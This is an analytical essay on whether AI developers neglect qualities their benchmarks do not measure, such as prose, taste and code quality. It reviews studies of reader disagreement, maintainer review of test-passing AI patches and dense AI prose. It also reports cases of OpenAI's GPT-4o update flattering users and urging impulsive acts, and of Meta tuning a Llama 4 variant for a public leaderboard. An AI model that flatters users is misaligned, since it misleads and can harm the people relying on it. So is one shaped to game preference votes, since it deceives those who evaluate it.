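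Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier collections of stories, with 101 readers in total. Business students in one collection preferred the AI text 57.59% of the time. Experts preferred it 13.12% of the time in another collection and 2.16% in a third. These figures exaggerate the difference between the readers, because the students compared AI with average writers, while the experts compared it with a leading novelist or stories from *The New Yorker*.

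The team's other result is more convincing. They trained a separate program to predict each reader's choices from 17 features of the text, then grouped readers by which features mattered most. The readers fell into two clusters, one mostly lay and the other mostly expert, even though the grouping didn't use information about expertise. The lay cluster put more weight on vocabulary, sentence complexity and readability, while the expert cluster put more weight on variety of themes, rhythm and changes of emotion.

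### Where a shared standard comes from

Experts might agree because training helps them notice real qualities, or because it passes on one group's preferences. Pierre Bourdieu, who tied taste to social class, favoured the second explanation. Celine Nguyen summarises *Distinction*, his study of French tastes, as arguing that people learn the styles and codes of the elite partly to gain "cultural capital" and so rise in society.

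If Bourdieu is right, high agreement among experts may only show that they went to similar schools, as the writers in Chakrabarty's experiment did. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, who found that American writing programmes moved from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in later decades. Graduates from the same period might therefore agree with one another but disagree with those from the other period. But schooling could teach people to read more closely as well as pass on a group's habits, so tracing a standard to schooling doesn't prove it wrong.

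Nguyen finds Bourdieu too cynical. She always orders cardamom pastries because a former girlfriend used to bake them, so she got that taste from another person, but it had nothing to do with status. People also meet too many conflicting influences for any single one to determine their tastes. Nguyen sees no need to remove disagreement, because she thinks tastes that everyone shares are boring and that a dominant style usually provokes a backlash. A benchmark of expert opinion would then go out of date, perhaps faster if many models trained on it.

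Judges may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In *Contra Everyone On Taste*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates eight things that people conflate when they talk about taste and good art: immediate pleasure, novelty, a trained sense of balance and composition, a work's place in a conversation among artists, the knowledge needed to understand it, fashion, political message, and the power to transform someone. A general reader who prefers an easy poem may be reporting pleasure, while an expert who prefers a difficult one may be crediting its novelty. Both could be right, and a company that asked about pleasure and novelty separately might find much less disagreement.

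Alexander would ignore about half the items on the list and have people judge works without knowing where they came from. His own online test supports blind judging. More than 11,000 people looked at 50 pictures, about half of them AI-generated. Chen and colleagues report that 47% of the participants most hostile to AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite. Likewise, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) reports that Czech readers rated poems lower when they believed AI had written them, although the actual AI poems did as well as the human ones or better.

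But blind judging also hides qualities that depend on context. The game designer Frank Lantz objected that a work's meaning can't be separated from what came before and around it. A judge who sees a single AI story can't tell whether the model has written many others like it.

### Giving each reader a different model

If tastes really differ, a company could give each user the style that suits them. In the example with two groups, this would raise everyone's score from 6 to 9. Marco and colleagues argue for evaluation that accounts for who is reading, and they take a step towards it by modelling each reader separately.

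Predicting one person's taste from a few examples is hard, though. Baig and colleagues gave models individual researchers' earlier scores and comments, then asked them to predict new preferences. The models often relied on crude rules, such as that a researcher disliked projects with a lot of synthetic data. When the models already had the rubric, adding the examples raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59% to 66% and lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The test used so few pairs that both changes could be due to chance.

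Personalisation also can't help when people have to share the result. A company's website has one design at a time, and a research team with a limited budget has to fund one proposal and reject another. A model that served only people's existing tastes might also keep them from acquiring new ones, since it would have had no reason, for example, to offer Nguyen a cardamom bun. Letting users switch between a few distinct styles would avoid some of these problems, provided the company judged each style by the opinions of the people who like it and not by the average across all users.

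### Testing the judges

Alexander imagines a food critic who unknowingly tastes the same dish several times. If the critic's ratings of that dish matched no better than ratings of two different dishes, nobody would take the critic seriously. AI companies could test their readers in the same way. Suppose two readers choose the same passage 65% of the time. If they share a taste and differ only through noise, each should repeat their own choices about 65% of the time when they see the pairs again weeks later, and a larger panel would average out the noise. If each repeats their own choices 95% of the time, their tastes differ, and averaging their choices would hide the difference.

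The test should use ordinary outputs from two candidate versions of a model, in random order, instead of pairs chosen because one was plainly worse. It should also include experts from unconnected traditions, such as literary novelists, editors of popular fiction and critics from several countries, and let them discuss their choices to clear up misreadings. If Bourdieu is right, experts will agree mostly with others in their own tradition. If there is a common standard, judgments from different traditions should converge, especially after discussion, and a company would have good reason to train on the experts' verdict. If the traditions still disagree, the company will have to decide whose taste its model should have, which it can't do just by collecting more ratings.

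## Do higher scores bring the unscored qualities with them?

A company doesn't need to measure every quality if its work on mathematics and code also improves its model's prose. In the worked example with correctness and prose, prose was no longer neglected once each unit of work on correctness improved it as much as 0.38 units of direct work. This effect is hard to measure in a real model, but researchers have found that some qualities rise with test scores and others lag behind.

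### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.68 means that, of two models, the one that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

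Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this agreement with principal component analysis, which replaces many scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. One sum kept about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a science test to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) connects this kind of factor with Spearman's g, the common factor that psychologists find in people's scores on different mental tests.

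The next sum was barely larger than random data would produce. It was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest values all belonged to versions of Claude, and the five lowest to OpenAI models.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and companies improve each one separately because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, companies would improve their models' prose only if somebody paid for it.

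Comparing models from different years also inflates the correlations. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

| Year | Company A, mathematics | Company A, prose | Company B, mathematics | Company B, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Across the six models, the rank correlation between mathematics and prose is 0.83, but within each year the model with the better mathematics has the worse prose. A company choosing between two candidates built in the same month should compare models within a year, because a correlation across all years is very little help with that choice.

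None of the benchmarks with large weights in Epoch AI's common factor measures how well a model writes. The analysis shows that scored qualities rise together, but that may be because AI companies were working on each of them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Scores could also rise together because different benchmarks partly measure the same thing. This is a question of construct validity, or how well a test measures the quality it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, nearly all from 2024 or earlier.

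They separate the quality a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and the scoring rule. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task is to solve school word problems, and its rule is that the final answer must match exactly. A score can mislead if either the task or the rule is a poor measure of the quality. For instance, problems from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them wouldn't predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

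Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the quality they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and human ratings in 13.0%. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that got better at following format instructions would score higher on tests of science, law and coding without getting any better at those subjects.

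A benchmark for prose would need evidence that its scores agree with other good measures of prose, such as editors' blind verdicts, and that they don't merely follow some other ability. The second requirement is hard to establish. If prose scores rose with mathematics scores, improvement in mathematics might have carried over to prose, or the prose test might reward accuracy. One way to tell would be to compare models with equal mathematics scores and see whether readers still preferred the ones with higher prose scores.

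### Models that people prefer

Human preference and test scores have at least partly diverged in the past. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, beat the older GPT-4o in 56.8% to 63.2% of human comparisons (a lead of about 48 to 94 Elo points) but trailed other models in coding. These results show that a model can please people without leading in coding. Because they involve different opponents, they don't show that people preferred GPT-4.5 to the models that coded better.

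In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 led an index of objective tests while Claude models led rankings based on human preference. This is better evidence of a gap, because the models were competing at the same time. A similar gap remained in November 2026 on the office-work test AA-Briefcase, where Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon had nearly equal rubric scores but Opus was well ahead in head-to-head comparisons.

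These cases are compatible with a high correlation across all models. The leading models have similar test scores, so even a modest difference in style can change which one people prefer. But a preference ranking doesn't measure the unscored qualities either, since people may choose an answer for being more useful, more flattering or better written.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more exact comparison, because automated tests can show whether code works and a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept it. For its *Research Update* (2025), the AI evaluation non-profit METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work.

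| Problem | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

Code that worked was hardly better documented or formatted than code that didn't. With only four successes, each one changes a percentage by 25 points, so the figures can't rule out a moderate link. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks.

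A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency.

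Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores fell by about 24 percentage points on average when maintainers' decisions replaced the automated tests. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. The gap therefore includes errors that the tests missed as well as matters of taste.

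Three of the models had almost the same number of patches pass the tests: 61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Models that pass tests about equally well can evidently differ in how well they write code, as we would expect if higher scores didn't necessarily bring code quality with them.

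The results over time offer more support for spillover. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 most of the improvement was in code quality. Maintainers' approval seemed to rise about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that the gap was widening is weak. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was a by-product of better coding and how much Anthropic had deliberately worked for.

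METR doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

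The newest model in that study dates from 2025, and companies now score directly whether code is acceptable, for example with FrontierCode 2.0. Progress on that benchmark will show that models write more acceptable code, but it won't be evidence that unscored qualities improve along with scored ones.

Newer results on other kinds of work are mixed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's November 2026 tests, which included tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most models also did no better than guessing on the research proposals in *TASTE*. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier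 "clearly below the bar". The models' judgement has improved but lags behind their coding, and direct training could explain the improvement just as well as spillover.

### Prose that is hard to read

Work on correctness may even make prose worse. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted features that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading, such as unusual word sequences, long distances between grammatically related words, strings of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail").

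The team collected 120 chats, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays from nine recent models and five small, mostly older ones. For comparison, they used film subtitles, posts from technical help sites, and 2,934 highly rated student essays on the same topics as the models' essays.

All nine recent models used more unusual word sequences than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs for living things. Most also put more distance between grammatically linked words and used more strings of nouns. Film subtitles are a poor match for a chat with an assistant, so the essays offer the fairest comparison. The models' essays also differed from the students', although several of the effects were smaller than in chats and coding sessions.

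Clark and colleagues also had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but roughly keeps the meaning. Most of the difficult features became rarer, so the models could have said much the same thing more simply. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it changed the small Llama models' output much less.

The Olmo results are the most directly relevant to spillover because these models share a pretrained base. The effects were small in the base model, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the version trained to reason. This fits the idea that training for correct answers makes prose denser, though the versions differ in other ways too.

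Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is pressure to pack a lot of information into few words. When a program checks only the final answer, nobody has to understand the text before it, and models have limited space to work in. To test part of this idea, they trained a small model to turn structured data into English sentences. They rewarded it for accuracy and, in some runs, penalized it for length. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as with or without an optional "that".

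People use both versions, depending on the context. With any length penalty and no penalty for drifting from the original model, every run ended with an almost total preference for the shorter version. This preference spread to similar constructions that weren't in the training data, but to only one of four unrelated kinds. Without a length penalty, some runs favoured the long version and others the short one. In this experiment, the length penalty, rather than the reward for accuracy, consistently made the language denser. If the same is true of large models, companies could fix much of the problem without giving up any accuracy.

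One recent pair of models suggests that higher scores can bring unscored qualities with them. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and eight of those differences were too large to plausibly be due to chance. The newer model's writing is easier to read by these measures, which may or may not be because Anthropic worked on it.

The study did not test whether readers understood the text. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, came closer by training a program on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long readers spend on each word. They applied it to 496 articles by people and to AI rewrites with roughly the same content. The rewrites had longer predicted reading times per word but fewer words, so the predicted total was slightly lower. Readers of dense prose may therefore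 lose no time overall, unless they have to reread it.

The two studies had different results on predictability. Cekini and colleagues found that the AI rewrites were more predictable in context than the originals, while Clark and colleagues found less predictable word sequences. The difference may come from the task, since a model that rewrites an article has a human text to follow. Both studies concern ease of reading, which is only one part of good prose and doesn't determine whether a sentence is beautiful or dull.

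### When users write the test

A model may also have a quality that standard tests don't reveal. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, people most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their style and way of working. The team then studied 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, videos and news articles. They found that people who test models informally adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. For instance, a cook might ask for an explanation that uses kitchen examples and then judge whether it feels familiar.

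Itzhak and colleagues automated this practice. A language model takes a short description of a user and works out what that person would ask and value. It then rewrites coding benchmark problems to suit the person, and other models judge pairs of answers from the person's point of view. As a control, the team also rewrote the problems without personalising them. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

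| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewrite | Personalised rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Neutral rewrites hardly changed the results, but personalised ones changed which model won among beginners and intermediate users. Against GPT-4o, GPT-5.1's win rate among beginners rose even more, from 9% to 94%. GPT-5.1 could apparently write answers that suited beginners, but mostly did so only when the problem gave some sign of who was asking.

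The problems were short, and the judges included GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.1 also wrote some of the personalised problems, which may have favoured it. A study with real users would have to confirm the effect. If the effect is real, some of the gap between scores and experience comes from testing with bare questions, and a company that measured spillover only with such questions would underestimate it.

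### Measuring the spillover

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that no company has trained for and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. If they do, that would be evidence of a deep ability shared across tasks. But outsiders don't know what companies trained on, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make spillover to untrained tasks look rarer than it is.

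An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could train one copy of a model only on mathematics and code, with automatic checks as the reward, and train other copies directly on prose for different lengths of time. Readers would then compare each copy's writing with the original model's, without knowing which was which. If ten days of training on mathematics and code improved the prose as much as two days of training on prose, the spillover would be 0.2, about half the level at which neglect disappeared in the worked example. If readers preferred the original model's writing to that of the copy trained on mathematics and code, the spillover would be negative.

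The researchers should repeat the mathematics and code training with and without a length penalty, to separate the effects of rewarding correctness and rewarding brevity. They should also ask about clarity and rhythm separately, because one could improve while the other gets worse. All the copies should write from the same supplied facts, or readers may prefer a better-informed answer to a better-written one. Some requests should mention who is asking, given what Itzhak and colleagues found.

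Small effects would take many comparisons to detect. If readers chose the mathematics-trained copy 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons on different requests would usually be enough to distinguish this from an even split. At 53%, the experiment would need about 2,200. Outsiders can't retrain closed models such as Claude or GPT, but they could start with an openly published model such as Olmo 3. Small models may behave differently from the largest ones, so the experiment should cover several sizes to see whether the spillover grows with size.

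## Do companies neglect what they do not measure?

Experiments on open models can show whether neglect is likely, but people at each company decide what to train for and when to release. OpenAI has publicly regretted two such decisions, one that led ChatGPT to flatter its users and one that made its writing worse.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had looked helpful when staff tested them separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was reasonable to add, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to click thumbs-up on answers that agree with them. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had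 been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good results against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the results and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Days later it called the launch "the wrong call" and said that testers had noticed something its metrics had missed.

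The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a fuller account that November. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the winning candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to HH, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's account says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it did reach the review, the people who approved the launch had a much clearer warning than "slightly off".

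The Times also reports that the version OpenAI went back to, called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote after the launch that "the last couple of" updates, which include GG, had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. It seems to have accepted a known fault in order to keep qualities that had scores.

Sycophancy wasn't especially hard to measure, either. Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, and OpenAI was working on one of its own. The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can neglect a quality it hasn't yet measured, but we can't learn much from it about qualities that nobody knows how to measure. It is also partly a case of Goodhart's law, because flattery raised the figures OpenAI was using to judge whether people found the model useful.

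### GPT-5.2's prose

The second case is closer to the worked example in which correctness and prose compete for effort. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released almost a year earlier. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, with good reason, in his view. "We have limited bandwidth here," he said, "and sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

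The launch announcements fit this account. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, but promoted GPT-5.2 mainly for spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops*, cites a reviewer who also found a "flatter tone" and worse translation.

Altman's explanation is about priorities, not measurement, and a company with a perfect test of prose might have made the same choice. But the two causes are hard to separate, because managers probably find it easier to prioritise work whose progress they can see. If someone at OpenAI had compared GPT-5.2's prose with GPT-4.5's before the launch, and OpenAI released the model anyway, the cause was priorities, but if nobody had, the lack of a measurement at least contributed. We don't know which happened. Altman's words "screwed up" slightly favour the second possibility, because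 they suggest that the decline was larger than OpenAI had expected, though he may just have been apologising.

The startup investor Jared Friedman blames both causes. In Y Combinator's *Requests for Startups*, a list of companies the firm would like to fund, he writes that models have become worse at writing as they improved at code and mathematics. He thinks that the reward signals that help with code "actively flatten voice and style", and that the big companies will always pick coding if they have to choose. Friedman offers no data, and he is trying to recruit founders. The small experiment by Clark and colleagues pointed to a different cause, a penalty on length.

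A third explanation, from Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, is that companies train models to appeal to broad audiences, while good writing needs a strong personal voice. If so, collecting more ratings from the general public would make the prose blander.

### How people received later models

OpenAI said it would fix the problem, and many users thought GPT-5.4 did. Altman called it his favourite model to talk to and admitted that "we have missed the mark on model personality for awhile". *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* collects dozens of early reactions. The journalist Kelsey Piper found the prose "consistently not-annoying", and another user, Nabeel Qureshi, thought OpenAI had removed many of the robotic mannerisms. Simon Smith said it was the first model that could edit his writing without changing his style. Others still found it stiff, or thought its style was worse than Claude's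 or Gemini's.

These are the opinions of enthusiasts, but they bear on Friedman's claim. GPT-5.4 kept the coding ability of the specialised model before it, and many people liked its writing better. Training for code evidently doesn't have to make prose worse with each release, so GPT-5.2's poor prose was probably avoidable.

The same reactions suggest that the improvement was uneven. Matt Shumer, who called GPT-5.4 the best model in the world, said its taste in web design was "FAR behind" that of two rivals and asked why this was so hard to fix. Altman replied that OpenAI would be able to fix it.

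Complaints about prose came back later in 2026. The AI Downside's *‘It Answers in Poetry Now’* (2026) gathered a week of Reddit posts in August from people who found Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT wordier and harder to read, some of whom were going back to older versions. The site exists to document AI's faults, and a collection of complaints can't show how many users agree. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* argues that the best AI writing has hardly improved since GPT-3, which was already very good over short stretches. This complaint differs from Friedman's, because prose that stays the same while coding improves would still count as neglected.

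### How a quality drops out of sight

In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter suggests how neglect of unmeasured abilities might sustain itself. He works on AI that supports patients and has repeatedly seen models write things that upset them, so he welcomed GPT-4.5's greater emotional sensitivity. A journalist suggested to him that people see such abilities as less interesting and important because standard benchmarks can't assess them. Reiter suspected the journalist was being provocative, but he thinks the danger is real.

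Reiter says that few people want to build benchmarks for emotional sensitivity, which makes the ability seem unimportant, so even fewer people want to build them. He tried to get support for such a benchmark himself and failed. Meanwhile, he says, companies compete on mathematics problems and difficult science questions that very few users ask.

In the economists' model of the worker with two tasks, the employer still knows that the unmeasured task matters, whereas in Reiter's circle people stop believing that it does, which is closer to value capture. The circle could also explain why a measurable quality such as sycophancy went so long without a release test.

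But the circle seems to influence users less. GPT-4.5 trailed other models in coding, yet nearly a year later people still remembered its writing and complained that GPT-5.2's was worse, and Altman named GPT-4.5 as the model to beat. Reiter accepts that people will choose models by their own needs, but he worries that they will have worse models to choose from.

Some people who run rankings share that worry. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) uses data from Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, on roughly 700 text models. He argues that models still have gaps despite rising scores, including in work "whose quality is difficult to specify".

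### Tuning for a public vote

Chatbot Arena could in principle correct this neglect. Visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, so their votes can reflect style, tone and anything else they notice. Two disputes arose in 2025 over how companies competed for those votes.

When Meta released Llama 4 that April, it had entered a different version in the Arena from the one people could download. The Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customised model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to Surge AI, which sells expert judgements and so competes with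 public voting, the model answered a question about the time with several bulleted options. Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

The downloadable version later entered the ranking in about 32nd place, according to a user's post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental".

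Meta didn't offer the customised model for download, so the tuning mainly misled people about what they were getting. The tuning also hurt Meta. Yann LeCun, who has since left the company, says in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved in the Llama 4 results and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

The second dispute was about private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 unreleased model variants that Meta had tested on the Arena's main ranking before the Llama 4 launch. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete there.

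A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score owes part of that score to luck. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

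Arena replied that the difference between the two scores was within the expected noise, and that fresh votes after a release soon remove the bias. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains, but their simulation used a spread of scores they had chosen themselves. Arena seems to be right that luck matters little, since even a 20-point lead means winning only 53% of comparisons. However, as Willison complained, its first response didn't address the incentive. A company that can test dozens of variants and hide the failures has a strong incentive to keep adjusting its model to voters' preferences.

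To see how much such adjustment could achieve, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, it beat a Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the comparisons. The MMLU result shows that the gains didn't spread to general knowledge, but not whether the answers became wordier or less honest, which a critic of such tuning would want to know.

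The voters' interests also limit what their votes can measure. Singh and colleagues mention a released sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that tuned its model to these voters might neglect literary prose.

If a company tests more than 10 variants at once, the Arena has promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model receives 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to go further and publish every variant's score.

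### Pressure in the other direction

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when it had only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" to go on and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations when it announced an update.

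That promise directly answers the charge that companies ignore what they can't score. GPT-5.2 came out later but probably didn't break the promise, because poor prose isn't on the list. The same document gives changes in tone or style as examples of subtle problems that real-world use helps reveal, which in practice means users find them first.

OpenAI remained under pressure to raise usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI could have pursued that goal without making the model flatter users, but HH had done well on a very similar measure.

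Companies have begun to advertise the qualities that critics say they neglect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it said that AI should be "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* promises "clearer, more natural writing", although none of its four section headings mentions writing and its first detailed results are for operating a computer. *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a similar emphasis on appearance. Such claims are easy to make, but they show that companies think customers care about these qualities, and they give disappointed customers a promise to cite.

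Customers can also complain or leave when they lose something they value, even if no benchmark measures it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and other older models with GPT-5, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction as the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored access to the older models within about a week.

But the backlash is weak evidence that customers will protect good writing. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better than its predecessors at creative writing, and some of the people who protested had formed strong emotional attachments to GPT-4o, whose flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that spring. Meanwhile, according to Altman, revenue from developers who build on OpenAI's models roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5's launch. Customers can make a company keep a quality they love, but that quality may just as easily be warmth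 or flattery as good prose, and customers who pay for code may press it to prioritize other qualities.

The informal polls in *GPT-5.4 Is a Substantial Upgrade* suggest the same. More people said they were switching to the new model for coding than for other tasks, even though nearly everyone agreed that its personality had improved. The respondents followed one writer on social media, so they may not be typical.

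### Records that would show a change

The GPT-4o case became famous because the testers were right. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. But nobody outside the company knows how often testers have had doubts about a model that turned out to be fine. Suppose they objected to 8 of 40 updates with good scores. If users later disliked 4 of those 8 but only 2 of the other 32, the chance that users would dislike an update would be 50% with an objection and about 6% without one, so an objection would easily justify a delay. If users disliked only 1 of the 8, an objection would be much weaker evidence of a problem.

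OpenAI could work out these rates if its testers wrote down their verdicts before seeing any scores and it kept those verdicts with the launch decision and users' later reactions. The clearest sign of a change in practice would be OpenAI holding back an update with good A/B results because testers objected. For GPT-5.2, the useful records would be any pre-launch comparisons of its prose with GPT-4.5's, and the staff time and computing power that went into writing.

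Outsiders can collect some evidence without the companies' help. *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) describes how a firm called Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT and found that "I'd" had become much more common in the answers. Counting a word doesn't measure quality, but researchers could save every new version's answers to the same prompts and ask readers to compare them without knowing which were newer. They could then check whether the company's release notes mentioned any decline in the prose before users complained.

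## What happens when taste itself becomes the training target?

A company that regrets neglecting its model's prose can collect readers' judgements and train on them. This might improve the writing, or only add more of the features that judges tend to reward. Several teams have tried parts of this procedure on fiction and design.

### From votes to a reward model

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for short stories from Reddit votes. Users of one forum write stories for a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like, so any two stories for the same prompt can be compared by their votes. Older stories have more time to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the newer story had more. Each story also needed at least 10 votes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the team removed pairs until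 longer and shorter stories won equally often.

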